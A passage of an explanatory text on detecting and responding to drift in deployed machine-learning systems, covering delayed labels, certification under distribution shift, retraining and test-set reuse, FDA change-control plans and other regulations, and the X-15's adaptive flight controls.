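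A label may arrive long after the decision. If a hospital randomly chooses 100 patients a week and records whether each one dies or is hospitalized within 90 days, choosing 800 patients takes eight weeks, and the last outcomes arrive almost 13 weeks later. The hospital would therefore notice a doubled error rate after about five months.

Counting outcomes as they come in is quicker but misleading, because a patient who dies in the first week is counted at once, while a patient who stays well is counted only after 90 days. The earliest results therefore make patients look sicker than they are. The hospital has to wait until 90 days have passed for everyone in a group, or use statistical methods that allow for the unfinished cases.

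Labels that exist only for flagged cases cause a worse problem. At a prevalence of 10%, the earlier medical alarm flags 90 of 100 ill patients, along with 90 healthy ones. If doctors test only flagged patients, the records contain 90 cases, all flagged, so the alarm's sensitivity looks like 100%. If its real sensitivity drops to 60%, the records contain 60 cases, again all flagged, so the apparent sensitivity is still 100% and the disease seems to have become rarer.

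The records would contain one hint, a fall in the share of correct alarms from 50% to 40%, but a real fall in prevalence would have the same effect. To tell the two causes apart, the hospital has to test some patients whom the alarm did not flag. About 1.2% of unflagged patients had the disease before the change and 4.7% afterwards, so a sample of roughly 140 would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sample must be random, because doctors choosing which unflagged patients to test will pick the ones who look ill.

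### Guarantees that don't survive the shift

Labels can also support a formal guarantee about a model's answers. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence score is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a person. They asked how many labelled cases are needed to certify that at least 90% of the system's answers are right.

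If the true error rate among those answers is 5%, 179 labelled answers give an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate. Certifying 50 groups separately, such as 50 kinds of request, takes 450 labelled answers per group, because the chance of any wrong certificate across all of them must stay below 5%. The distance from the limit matters much more than the number of groups. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 labelled answers, about 30 times as many. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to design in some margin, since a model that only just meets its requirement takes far more labelled answers to check.

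Priye and colleagues then tested what happens to the certificate when conditions change. They used five trained models, with 30 repetitions for each, on CLINC, a benchmark of short written requests that a model must sort by purpose. About 6% of the requests in the original data matched none of the model's categories. When they raised this share to 30%, the old policy's precision (the share of its answers that were right) fell to 75.3%.

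This was a label shift, and reweighting the old data could correct for it. With the exact new label shares, precision recovered to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. When the researchers had to estimate the shares, it answered 68.7% of requests at 86.7% precision, below the 90% target.

Concept shift was harder to repair. The researchers kept the requests the same and turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting couldn't help because the inputs hadn't changed. At a severity of 5%, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. At 10%, none of the repetitions produced a certificate, so the system answered no requests.

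The researchers also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for changes at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% concept shift only 11.3% of the time. Until it detected the shift, the system would have kept answering under a certificate that no longer applied. The test used text requests with a target of 90%, and a safety-critical target would require far more labels.

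### Choosing a response

An alarm doesn't specify a response. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, tested Drift2Act, a program that chooses one automatically. It uses MMD, entropy and the accuracy of the model's confidence scores to estimate the probability of four situations: no drift, covariate shift, concept shift, and drift that affects only a subgroup. It also requests labels for randomly chosen recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate.

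If the bound is at most 20%, the program continues or makes a correction that uses few resources. If the bound is higher, it hands cases to a person and schedules either a return to an earlier version or retraining. Each action has a resource score in arbitrary units, ranging from 0.05 for a label to 12 for retraining, with 0.3 for a handover and 1.5 for a return to an earlier version.

The researchers compared six strategies on three simulated streams of data, with labels arriving 50 steps late. One stream used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and switched from hospital to hospital:

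| Strategy | Total cost | Safety violations | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Declining uncertain cases | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
| Drift2Act without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

On the other two streams, Drift2Act had one violation and none, compared with 63 and 52 for the alarm-only strategy. The alarm-only strategy detected the drift almost as quickly, taking 22 steps on the hospital images compared with 20 for Drift2Act, so nearly all of the difference came from what happened after detection. This is partly due to the setup of the comparison, because the alarm-only strategy never acts on its alarms, whereas a real hospital would eventually react.

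The results are encouraging but far from what a certified system would need. They are single figures with no indication of how much they vary between runs. The limit of 20% errors is very loose. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of labels, but at the paper's prices the program's total cost of 24.6 would cover at most 492. The guarantee also requires a random sample from the most recent cases, but with a delay of 50 steps the newest labels aren't available yet, so the bound applies to an earlier period.

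Most of the program's corrections would also be prohibited for a frozen, certified model, because recalibration, adaptation and retraining all produce a version that no authority has approved. The operator could still request labels, hand cases to a person, or return to an earlier approved version. Returning to an earlier version helps when a faulty update caused the problem, but an older model has no particular advantage if the world has changed.

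### Who has to act

Ratiu and colleagues describe how engineers can respond to increased risk in a vehicle fleet under UL 4600. Engineers can revise the safety case and its indicators, restrict operation, or change the system itself. They can restrict operation by lowering speeds, closing certain areas to the vehicles, or, at the extreme, grounding the whole fleet. They must respond faster when the fleet is larger or the risk has increased more. A monthly review may be enough for ten vehicles, but with 100,000 on the road, the same fault could cause many accidents before the next meeting.

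Restricting operation is often the only response that is fast enough, so the person who watches an indicator needs the authority to order it, or direct contact with someone who has that authority. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes such an arrangement for the BMW Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car by itself under limited conditions. When the system can't continue safely, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as bringing the car to a stop. A dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every such manoeuvre across the fleet. The paper gives the developers' own assessment that the system is operating within expected norms.

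A less drastic response is to revise the assumption. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) discusses automated trucks that must stop safely when they leave their permitted conditions, for example in snowfall. If an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers may find that the manoeuvre needs improvement, or only that the assumed rate was wrong and the threshold should move. Moving the threshold is sometimes right, but it is also the easiest way to silence an alarm. A sensible rule would require the same evidence for a new threshold as for the original, and a signature from someone outside the team that wants the change.

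Drift is harder for small operators to detect. The owner of one private aircraft makes too few approaches to detect anything short of a disaster. Only the manufacturer can combine results across the fleet, and it needs the owners' recordings to do so. Data and authority are often split in healthcare too. The hospital has the patients' outcomes and can switch an alert off, as the University of Michigan did in 2020, while the manufacturer controls the model and can compare many hospitals. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor AI performance in healthcare.

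Regulators have begun to address drift in deployed systems. The standard on automated lane keeping requires car manufacturers to monitor their systems in the field. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. A request for comment imposes no duties, so a hospital that wants a manufacturer to watch for drift and report it has to put that obligation in its contract.

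## Replacing one frozen version with another

Cleaning a lens or tightening an operating limit may be enough to resolve a drift alarm. When the model itself has to change, engineers train a replacement on the ground while the old version stays in service. The landing aid's manufacturer might do this if labelled flights showed that the runway detector makes too many errors in low sun and that low-sun approaches have become common.

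### From field recordings to a candidate

The manufacturer first needs recordings of real approaches. Pictures that a run-time monitor flagged are easy to find, but monitors miss many errors, so the collection should also include a random sample of approaches. Engineers should set aside part of that sample for testing before training on the rest, and put all pictures of a given airport in the same set.

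People then label the pictures by the same written rules as before. If the earlier labellers had marked the inner edge of the runway paint and the new ones marked the outer edge, the detector would learn a mixture of the two. After a concept shift, the rules have changed, so someone also has to correct the old labels.

Training only on winter pictures could ruin the detector's summer performance, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Retraining therefore normally combines old and new data, as Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Engineers also have to release the exact network they tested, because training again, perhaps to include the test pictures, would produce a different one.

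### Which old evidence still counts

Change impact analysis identifies which parts of a product and its safety case a change affects. Picardi and colleagues say that current practice for a retrained model is to repeat the whole assurance process and write a new safety case. They propose "transfer assurance" instead, in which engineers re-examine only the affected parts. The name comes from transfer learning, a technique that keeps most of a network's layers fixed and retrains the others on new data.

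The process starts with monitors for the assumptions in the original model's safety case, much like those in the landing aid's register. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess what the change means for the safety case and record their reasons. They may decide a new operating restriction is enough. If the model has to change, they plan the retraining and the new assurance work together to keep as much evidence intact as possible. They then retrain, repeat the affected assurance work and update the monitors.

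For the landing aid, a sensible division of the evidence could look like this:

| Evidence for the old version | After retraining on low-sun pictures |
|---|---|
| Hazards and safety requirements | Valid if pilots use the aid in the same way |
| Limits of the operating envelope | Valid if nobody has changed them |
| Checks on the original pictures and labels | Valid if the right answers are the same |
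| Speed and memory use on the aircraft's computer | Mostly valid if the network has the same structure |
| Error rates, overall and in each condition | Invalid, so engineers must measure them again |
| Thresholds for monitors of the network's internal values | Invalid, so engineers must set and test them again |

Evidence about error rates takes the most data to produce, and none of it applies to the new version. Transfer assurance would save a lot of work on requirements and data but much less on testing.

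Fixed layers can sometimes reduce testing too. Suppose engineers retrain only the last layer, which computes a corner's horizontal position as a weighted sum of 512 values, each between 0 and 1. The fixed layers still produce the same 512 values for each picture, so engineers can calculate that if no weight changes by more than 0.001 pixels, the position can't move by more than about half a pixel in any picture.

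A change that small probably wouldn't fix the errors in low sun. If glare causes the earlier layers to lose information about the runway, adjusting the last layer can't recover it. The kind of retraining that preserves the most evidence may therefore be the least useful against drift.

Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that engineers train in increments. They also know of no guidance on whether to respond to a model's poor performance on one kind of case by collecting new data, relabeling existing data or restricting the system's use.

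### A better average with new errors

Suppose the old detector errs on 200 of 10,000 test approaches and the new one errs on 100. If the old detector handled 60 of those 100 correctly, only 40 of the old errors remain, so the update has fixed 160 errors and introduced 60 new ones.

The improvement is real, since two equally good detectors would almost never produce a split of 160 repaired errors to 60 new ones by chance. But the update reduces total harm only if a new error does, on average, less than about 2.7 times (160/60) as much harm as a repaired one. A detector that misses a runway 6 km away may well find it in the next picture, while a plausible false runway 500 metres from touchdown could do far more damage.

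New errors can also be concentrated in one condition. When engineers retrained the earlier detector on winter images, the new errors were concentrated in high sun. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 approaches were over snow, and that the old detector erred on 10 of them. If the update corrects 5 of those errors but introduces 50 new ones over snow, the error rate there rises from 2% to 11%, even though the overall rate halves.

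An acceptance rule should therefore include a limit for each named condition, and a stricter limit on dangerous errors that the old version didn't make. Forbidding new errors altogether would block almost any retrained network. It would also be hard to verify, because testing 4,600 approaches without finding a new error would only show, with 99% confidence, that the update causes new errors on fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches.

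### How reuse spoils a test set

A manufacturer that has paid for 10,000 labelled test approaches will want to use them for every release, but the results become less trustworthy with each reuse. If 20 candidate detectors all have a true error rate of 2%, each rate measured on 10,000 independent approaches has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are also unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 1.74%, which would be reported as a 13% reduction in errors even though its true rate is still 2%.

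A pass mark has the same weakness. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 useless updates will pass. The problem gets worse if engineers can see which pictures a candidate failed on, because they will collect similar ones for training. The test set then gradually turns into a second validation set.

The usual remedy is to keep the test data away from the developers, as in EASA's landing-aid example. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA calls for such "sequestered" test data in its guidance on planned updates. An independent group can hold the data and tell the developers only whether a candidate passed.

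This limits what the developers can learn. There is one candidate in the first round, two possible candidates in the second (one to follow a pass and one to follow a failure), four in the third, and so on. Over ten rounds, at most 1,023 different candidates could ever be tested, however the developers use the results. A pass mark strict enough to allow for all 1,023 requires about 3.6 times as many test cases as a single test, whereas ten fresh test sets would require ten times as many. This advantage disappears if the independent group also gives the developers a list of the pictures the model failed on.

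When results are close, a test group could hold back the candidate until it has fresh data. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) deals with a related problem, the error rate of an AI analyst that judges one study after another while its own procedure keeps changing. That analyst can also defer a decision, by passing the study to a human expert instead of accepting or declining the finding.

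A test set goes out of date even if it is kept secret. Engineers can use a set from before the winter timetable to check whether an update has broken something that used to work, but they need recent recordings to measure how well the detector handles this year's approaches. An update made in response to drift therefore needs two test sets.

### Silent running, staged release and the way back

Once a candidate has passed its tests, it can run beside the old version. It receives the same pictures and its outputs go into a log, but the pilot sees only the old version's guidance. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering this method, called shadow deployment, as one way to show that a device performs as intended in realistic conditions.

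Silent running will reveal crashes, slow responses and changes in how often an alarm sounds. It can also reduce the labelling needed when the task has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a runway is closed. With the error counts above, the two versions would disagree on 220 of 10,000 cases. Labelling only those cases would show that the new version is right in 160 and the old one in 60. It would not reveal the 40 errors that both versions make, so engineers would still need a labelled random sample to estimate the new version's error rate.

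Nobody acts on a silent output, so this stage can't show how pilots or nurses will respond to the new version. It is also a weak test of a network that steers, such as a centreline tracker, because the old version keeps the aircraft near the line and the new one never has to recover from its own mistakes.

A staged release gives an update to a few users before the rest. Suppose an update adds one failure per 1,000 approaches, and each aircraft makes 200 approaches a year. If 10 aircraft use it for a month, they make about 167 approaches, and the chance of at least one added failure is 15%. With 100 aircraft, the chance is 81%. If all 1,000 aircraft received the update at once, there would be about 17 added failures that month. A staged release limits the harm of a bad update, but a small first stage gives little evidence that an update is good. The first aircraft also have to fly in varied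 conditions, since ten aircraft based at one sunny airport would reveal little.

The manufacturer's engineers must also be able to restore the whole certified baseline, including the image software and monitor thresholds as well as the old parameters. But if airports have moved their landing markings and the update trained the detector on the new positions, restoring the baseline would bring back the old mistakes, and switching the aid off would be safer.

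Software can enforce some of these steps. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, describe release pipelines that automatically block a model if it misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. Many of the 44 studies they reviewed proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production, so it's unclear how well these checks work in practice.

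### Approving changes in advance

An authority could approve the method of updating once instead of reviewing every new version from the beginning. The FDA does this for medical devices with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a plan for later changes that it authorises together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The FDA proposed PCCPs in 2019 because AI-enabled devices don't fit that expectation, and Congress later wrote them into law.

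The FDA issued its final guidance for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact.

In the description of modifications for a sepsis alert, the manufacturer might state that it will refit the model each year on recent hospital records, keeping the same inputs and purpose. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), an account of the December 2024 text, explains that the FDA wants only a limited number of modifications, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer must also state whether updates will be manual or automatic and how many of the installed devices will get them.

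The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain and test the model, and release updates. It names the triggers for retraining and the criteria an update must meet. Test data should be independent of the training data and come from several sites. If an update fails these criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record this and not release the update.

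In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each modification and weighs the benefits against the risks, including unintended bias. The manufacturer also considers how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect, which would matter if, for example, a hospital got a new threshold and a refitted model in the same year.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan without authorisation may face enforcement, up to seizure of the product. It needs the FDA's permission to change the plan. Modifications generally have to stay within the device's intended use, although Baumhardt notes that the guidance leaves some room for changes to the stated indications. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan does not give blanket permission for the model to learn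 in operation or to be replaced without restriction.

Baumhardt reports that an update's failure does not count as unresolvable if the manufacturer traces it to a cause unrelated to the plan, presumably one such as a fault in the test equipment. The manufacturer may then test again. Retesting once is reasonable, but a manufacturer that kept finding such causes and retesting on the same data would eventually pass by luck.

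### An update to a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a PCCP. The first update under the plan adds a second network, which also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity into account, and combines its result with the original network's. If any of the extra information is missing, the program uses version 1 instead.

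Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, a study with authors from the manufacturer. Version 1 identified 34 of the 83 patients with IPF and version 2 identified 37. Among the 217 patients with other diseases, correct results rose from 188 to 191.

The two versions gave different answers for 10 patients. Since version 2 gained six correct answers overall, it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. The same calculation for the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the type the product is meant for, gives five errors corrected and two introduced, so both new errors were in that group.

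The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the comparison between versions, but that test seems to have compared how often each version gave a positive result, which was 63 times for both. Comparing the eight errors that version 2 fixed with the two it introduced gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is still too weak to show that version 2 is better. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and not statistically significant.

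Under the plan, version 2 only had to show that its sensitivity and specificity were less than 10 percentage points below version 1's. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a process that advances changes only when performance "is maintained or improved". However, a version that found four fewer of the 83 patients could have met the 10-point margin if it agreed with version 1 on nearly all the others. The plan also requires sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Applied to the whole group, such a version would have failed the sensitivity minimum, because it would have found 30 of the 83 patients, which is not convincingly above 30%. Fixed minimums also prevent a gradual decline in which each release is slightly worse than the last but still within the margin.

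The example is weak evidence about repairing drift. The new network was trained on the same group of patients as version 1, so its training added no data from the field. The 300 test patients had also been used to validate version 1, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list as a limitation. Their records came from collections made between 2005 and 2018, so the results provide little evidence of how either version handles the scanners of 2026.

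### How often manufacturers use these plans

Few AI devices have a PCCP, but the counts differ. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports a study that found PCCPs for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 among 168 devices in 2024 alone, and *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, counts 30 among 295 in 2025. These last two counts total 58 in two years, more than the first study found in three.

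The FDA's records may explain part of the disagreement. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, examined 34 radiology devices with plans and found that the public database and the device's summary did not match for nine of them. By any of these counts, at least five in six devices have no plan.

The public also learns little about the plans that exist. The researchers in Eglovitch's report found that 72% of the published summaries covered all four elements they looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users. According to the radiology preprint, no public summary included continuous performance monitoring or drift triggers for retraining. The full plans may contain both, but a hospital can't tell from the summary whether its device will be retrained when the patient population changes.

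### Europe, road vehicles and aircraft

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider specified in advance for systems that keep learning after release. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others, mainly those for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028.

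*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description has to be, and finds no direct equivalent of "substantial modification" in EU medical device law. A manufacturer might therefore plan a change correctly under one law and still need a review under the other.

It is also unclear how to measure the size of a change. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, discuss the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, which use a threshold of one third of the original training computation. They cite the objection that some techniques substantially alter a model's behaviour with almost no computation. This is also true of simple models, where lowering an alarm threshold takes no training and can double the number of alarms.

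Road vehicles and aircraft stay largely under their own laws. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for road vehicles, whether or not the software contains machine learning. The manufacturer must hold a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its process of managing updates. For each update, it must determine whether the update affects any approved system and, if so, get the approval authority's agreement. An identification number shows which approved software a car is running. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to restore the previous version or go into a safe state. This requirement would not apply to a network that installs correctly but then makes errors in snow.

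In aviation, each version of a learned model needs new assurance. European rules let approved design organisations approve minor changes themselves, but EASA must approve major ones. EASA has not yet decided whether all retraining counts as a major change. If it does, EASA will have to approve every model retrained to correct drift.

| Rules | What can go ahead without a new approval by the authority | Main uncertainty |
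|---|---|---|
| FDA plans for medical devices | Changes in an authorised plan | How strictly manufacturers judge their own results |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes planned in the original assessment | How detailed the plan must be |
| UN Regulation 156 | Updates that leave approved systems unaffected | How to tell this for a neural network |
| European aviation | Minor changes by approved organisations | Whether retraining can ever be minor |

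### Speed against independent judgement

The argument for approval in advance is that delay also does harm. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep useful improvements from patients. As a rough example, suppose a program reads 200,000 scans a year and drift causes about 950 extra errors a year, the same increase as in the landing aid's low-sun example. According to Innolitics, the FDA took an average of 150 days to clear an AI device in 2025. The program would make about 390 extra errors in that time, not counting those made while the submission was being prepared.

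The argument against these plans is that the manufacturer judges its own work. The FDA sees the plan but may not see the results before release. The manufacturer decides whether a change fits the description, whether the new data are representative and whether a failed test was due to a flaw in the test rather than the model. It also has a commercial reason to release the new version. A specific enough plan leaves the manufacturer little to decide, but a more detailed plan is less likely to cover drift that nobody expected.

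The two risks can be compared for the same program. Suppose that a faulty update would add 2 percentage points of error for three months, or 1,000 errors. When drift is already causing 950 extra errors a year, a review that takes 150 days pays for itself only if it would catch such a fault in more than 39% of updates. No manufacturer that bad should have a plan in the first place. If the update is only an improvement that would prevent 100 errors a year, the wait costs 41 errors, and the review pays for itself if it catches a fault in slightly more than 4% of updates. The case for approval in advance is therefore much stronger for urgent repairs than for improvements such as Fibresolve's second network. (The calculation assumes that the update cures the drift completely, which favours speed.)

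Independent testing could provide some of both. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* considers updates that a manufacturer has chosen with the help of a language model acting as judge, and proposes that the manufacturer document an independent clinical evaluation of each one under its plan. The same rule would make sense for any large change, if an outside group held the test data and could return a result in days.

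A comparison with the old version also can't show that an update helps patients unless there is evidence that the old version did. Most cleared AI devices lack such evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that studies had evaluated only 0.2% of them on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

There seems to be no public study of whether devices updated under a PCCP have performed better or worse than devices whose updates the FDA reviewed one by one. So few plans are in use that such a study may not be possible for years.

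### When a supplier changes the model

All of this assumes that the manufacturer knows when its model changes. If the device sends its inputs to a model on another company's computers, the manufacturer may not know. That company could replace the model overnight, and the device in the hospital would still show the same version number and settings.

This arrangement is common in products built on generative AI, which produces new text or images. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that many of these products rely on technology from another company, which may update it after the device is released. The FDA discussed the problem in an August 2026 paper that imposes no requirements. Mondaq adds that manufacturers often know little about the outside model's training data or design, which makes it hard to tell whether an error comes from the device or the model.

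Parts of the system other than the model's parameters can also change. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), the method of retrieving documents, and guardrails, which restrict the model's answers. A supplier that changed one of these could truthfully say that the model is the same, even though its answers differ.

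The manufacturer can insist on a contract that forbids the supplier from altering a named version and requires enough notice before withdrawing it for the manufacturer to validate the next one. But suppliers do withdraw old versions eventually, so the manufacturer has to be ready to switch by a date the supplier chooses. Running its own copy of the model would give the manufacturer full control, if the supplier is willing to license one.

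The manufacturer can also check for unannounced changes by sending the same cases to the model every day and comparing the answers. If the model always gives the same answer to the same case, and a change affects 1% of cases, 160 test cases give an 80% chance of detecting it. But generative models often vary their answers. If 5% of answers already differ from one day to the next, detecting a change that raises this to 6% with the same probability takes about 3,100 cases. The check also doesn't show whether a change is harmful, so the manufacturer still has to find that out, and patients may receive a day's worth of untested answers before the check detects the change.

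The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that the agency has also suggested manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests on modified devices. Neither measure would work well for a hosted model unless the supplier has to announce its changes, because a manufacturer can't retest a modification it doesn't know about.

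A model that a supplier can replace at will isn't frozen in any useful sense, even if its parameters stay the same for months. Such a model might still be acceptable for drafting a letter that a doctor reads before signing. A sepsis alert is different, because a nurse can't check the patients for whom no alarm sounds. The alert's manufacturer would need the right to refuse a change, or the device would at least need to stop using the model after a change until someone has tested the new version.

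## Systems that go on learning in operation

A system with online learning changes itself, perhaps after every flight, without anyone deciding on each change as a supplier does when it replaces a model. An authority therefore can't examine each version before use. It would have to approve something else, such as the procedure that makes the changes, a range within which the system's parameters must stay, or a guard that limits the harm the system can do. European guidance currently rules out online learning in aircraft, and the FAA treats its assurance as a research topic, although aircraft that adjusted their own controls were flying in the 1960s.

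### The X-15's self-adjusting controls

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from dense air up to altitudes with almost no air. A given tail movement turns an aircraft much less in thin air than in dense air, so the control system has to vary its gain, the amount of tail movement it commands for a given error in the aircraft's rotation. Engineers can set the gain in advance for each speed and air pressure. The third X-15 instead used the MH-96 control system, which adjusted the gain itself during flight.

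NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that compared the aircraft's rotation with the response of a simple built-in model. The system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. Over 65 flights, the aircraft responded in nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers did not need accurate knowledge of its aerodynamics. The improvement was greatest during re-entry, when conditions varied most.

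NASA also found that the pilot's commands and stray signals could reduce the gain at bad moments. At other times the gain rose too far, and the aircraft's motions grew instead of dying out. Pilots also generally didn't notice when electronic components failed, partly because the gain adapted to compensate and so hid the fault.

### The accident of November 1967

Major Michael Adams died on 15 November 1967 when his X-15 broke up in flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the accident to a wingtip experiment that nobody had been required to test for high-altitude conditions. One minute after the aircraft's release, arcing from the experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system, and the controls became unreliable. Ground controllers had signs of trouble but kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. The aircraft entered a spin almost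 four minutes after release and came out of it into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96, its adaptive control system, began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, and the evidence suggests that Adams forgot to disengage it when he took manual control. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

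The accident is weak evidence against adaptation in general. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, examine electrical, control and instrument failures together, and with those failures the aircraft might have been lost even under a fixed controller. The accident is better evidence against relying on a person to switch an adaptive system off, because the pilot is likely to be busiest when the system most needs to be switched off.

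### Certifying the rule that makes the changes

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in simulation and designed an adaptive controller that they call provably correct. A proof of this kind can cover every adjustment a controller might make.

Let x be an unwanted rotation that changes at the rate ax + u, where u is the control action and a is a constant that nobody knows. The controller applies u = −kx and raises its gain k at the rate x². Let k* = a + 1 and define

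V = ½x² + ½(k − k*)².

The rate of change of V is then

x(ax − kx) + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −x².

V can't be negative, and it falls as long as any rotation remains, so the rotation dies out whatever the value of a. An authority could in principle approve this rule without knowing which gains it will produce.

The proof assumes that the controls can act as strongly as necessary. If u can't exceed 10 and a is 2, a rotation above 5 will grow no matter what the gain is. The rule also never lowers k, so constant sensor noise would keep raising it until delays that the equation omits made the aircraft oscillate. Better designs handle some of these problems. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes one that allows for limits on how far the control surfaces can move.

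It is much harder to prove anything similar about a learning runway detector. A flight controller can measure almost immediately whether the aircraft rotated as commanded, but a detector in service seldom receives the correct positions of the runway's corners. The X-15 also had one gain for each of its three axes, whereas a network may have millions of parameters. In a 2015 report for NASA on certifying adaptive systems, Rockwell Collins and SIFT identified a broader obstacle: engineers seeking civil certification are expected to specify and verify correct behaviour completely before operation.

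### A box of permitted parameters

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) propose certifying a region of parameters instead. Every version inside the region has a guaranteed minimum performance on the original task, so the model can change within the region without a new proof. This would provide a useful limit on what a change can do, which is usually missing according to the argument for freezing.

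The simplest region is a box, which gives each parameter a lower and an upper limit. Take a tiny classifier that multiplies two features of a picture by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results, and reports a closed runway if the total is positive. For a closed runway with features 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. If each weight can move by up to r, the lowest possible score is

1.3 − (0.8 + 0.3)r = 1.3 − 1.1r.

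With r = 1 this is still positive, so every classifier in the box gets the picture right. A harder picture of a closed runway, with features 0.2 and 0.3, scores only 0.1, and its lowest possible score is 0.1 − 0.5r. To guarantee a correct answer on that picture as well, engineers would have to keep r below 0.2, so they have to choose between higher guaranteed accuracy and more room to learn.

For a full network, the method works as follows:

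1. Software carries the lower and upper limits through each layer to the output, which costs at most about four times as much as an ordinary calculation.
2. For each test example, it compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for every wrong one. If the right answer still wins, no version in the box can get that example wrong.
3. An algorithm enlarges the box while penalising any shortfall from the required accuracy. It uses a smooth approximation of accuracy during this search and the real accuracy for the final certificate.
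4. Any training method can then propose an update. If a parameter lies outside its limits, software moves it back to the nearest one.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training method, so it holds even if an attacker chose the data.

It does depend on how well the test examples represent the original task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for chance with a margin of

√[ln(1/β) / (2N)],

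where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. For 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take 2.3 million examples. Other formulas give tighter limits when errors are rare, but then nearly every test picture has to survive the worst version in the box. As with any test, the final check needs fresh examples.

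### What the box leaves out

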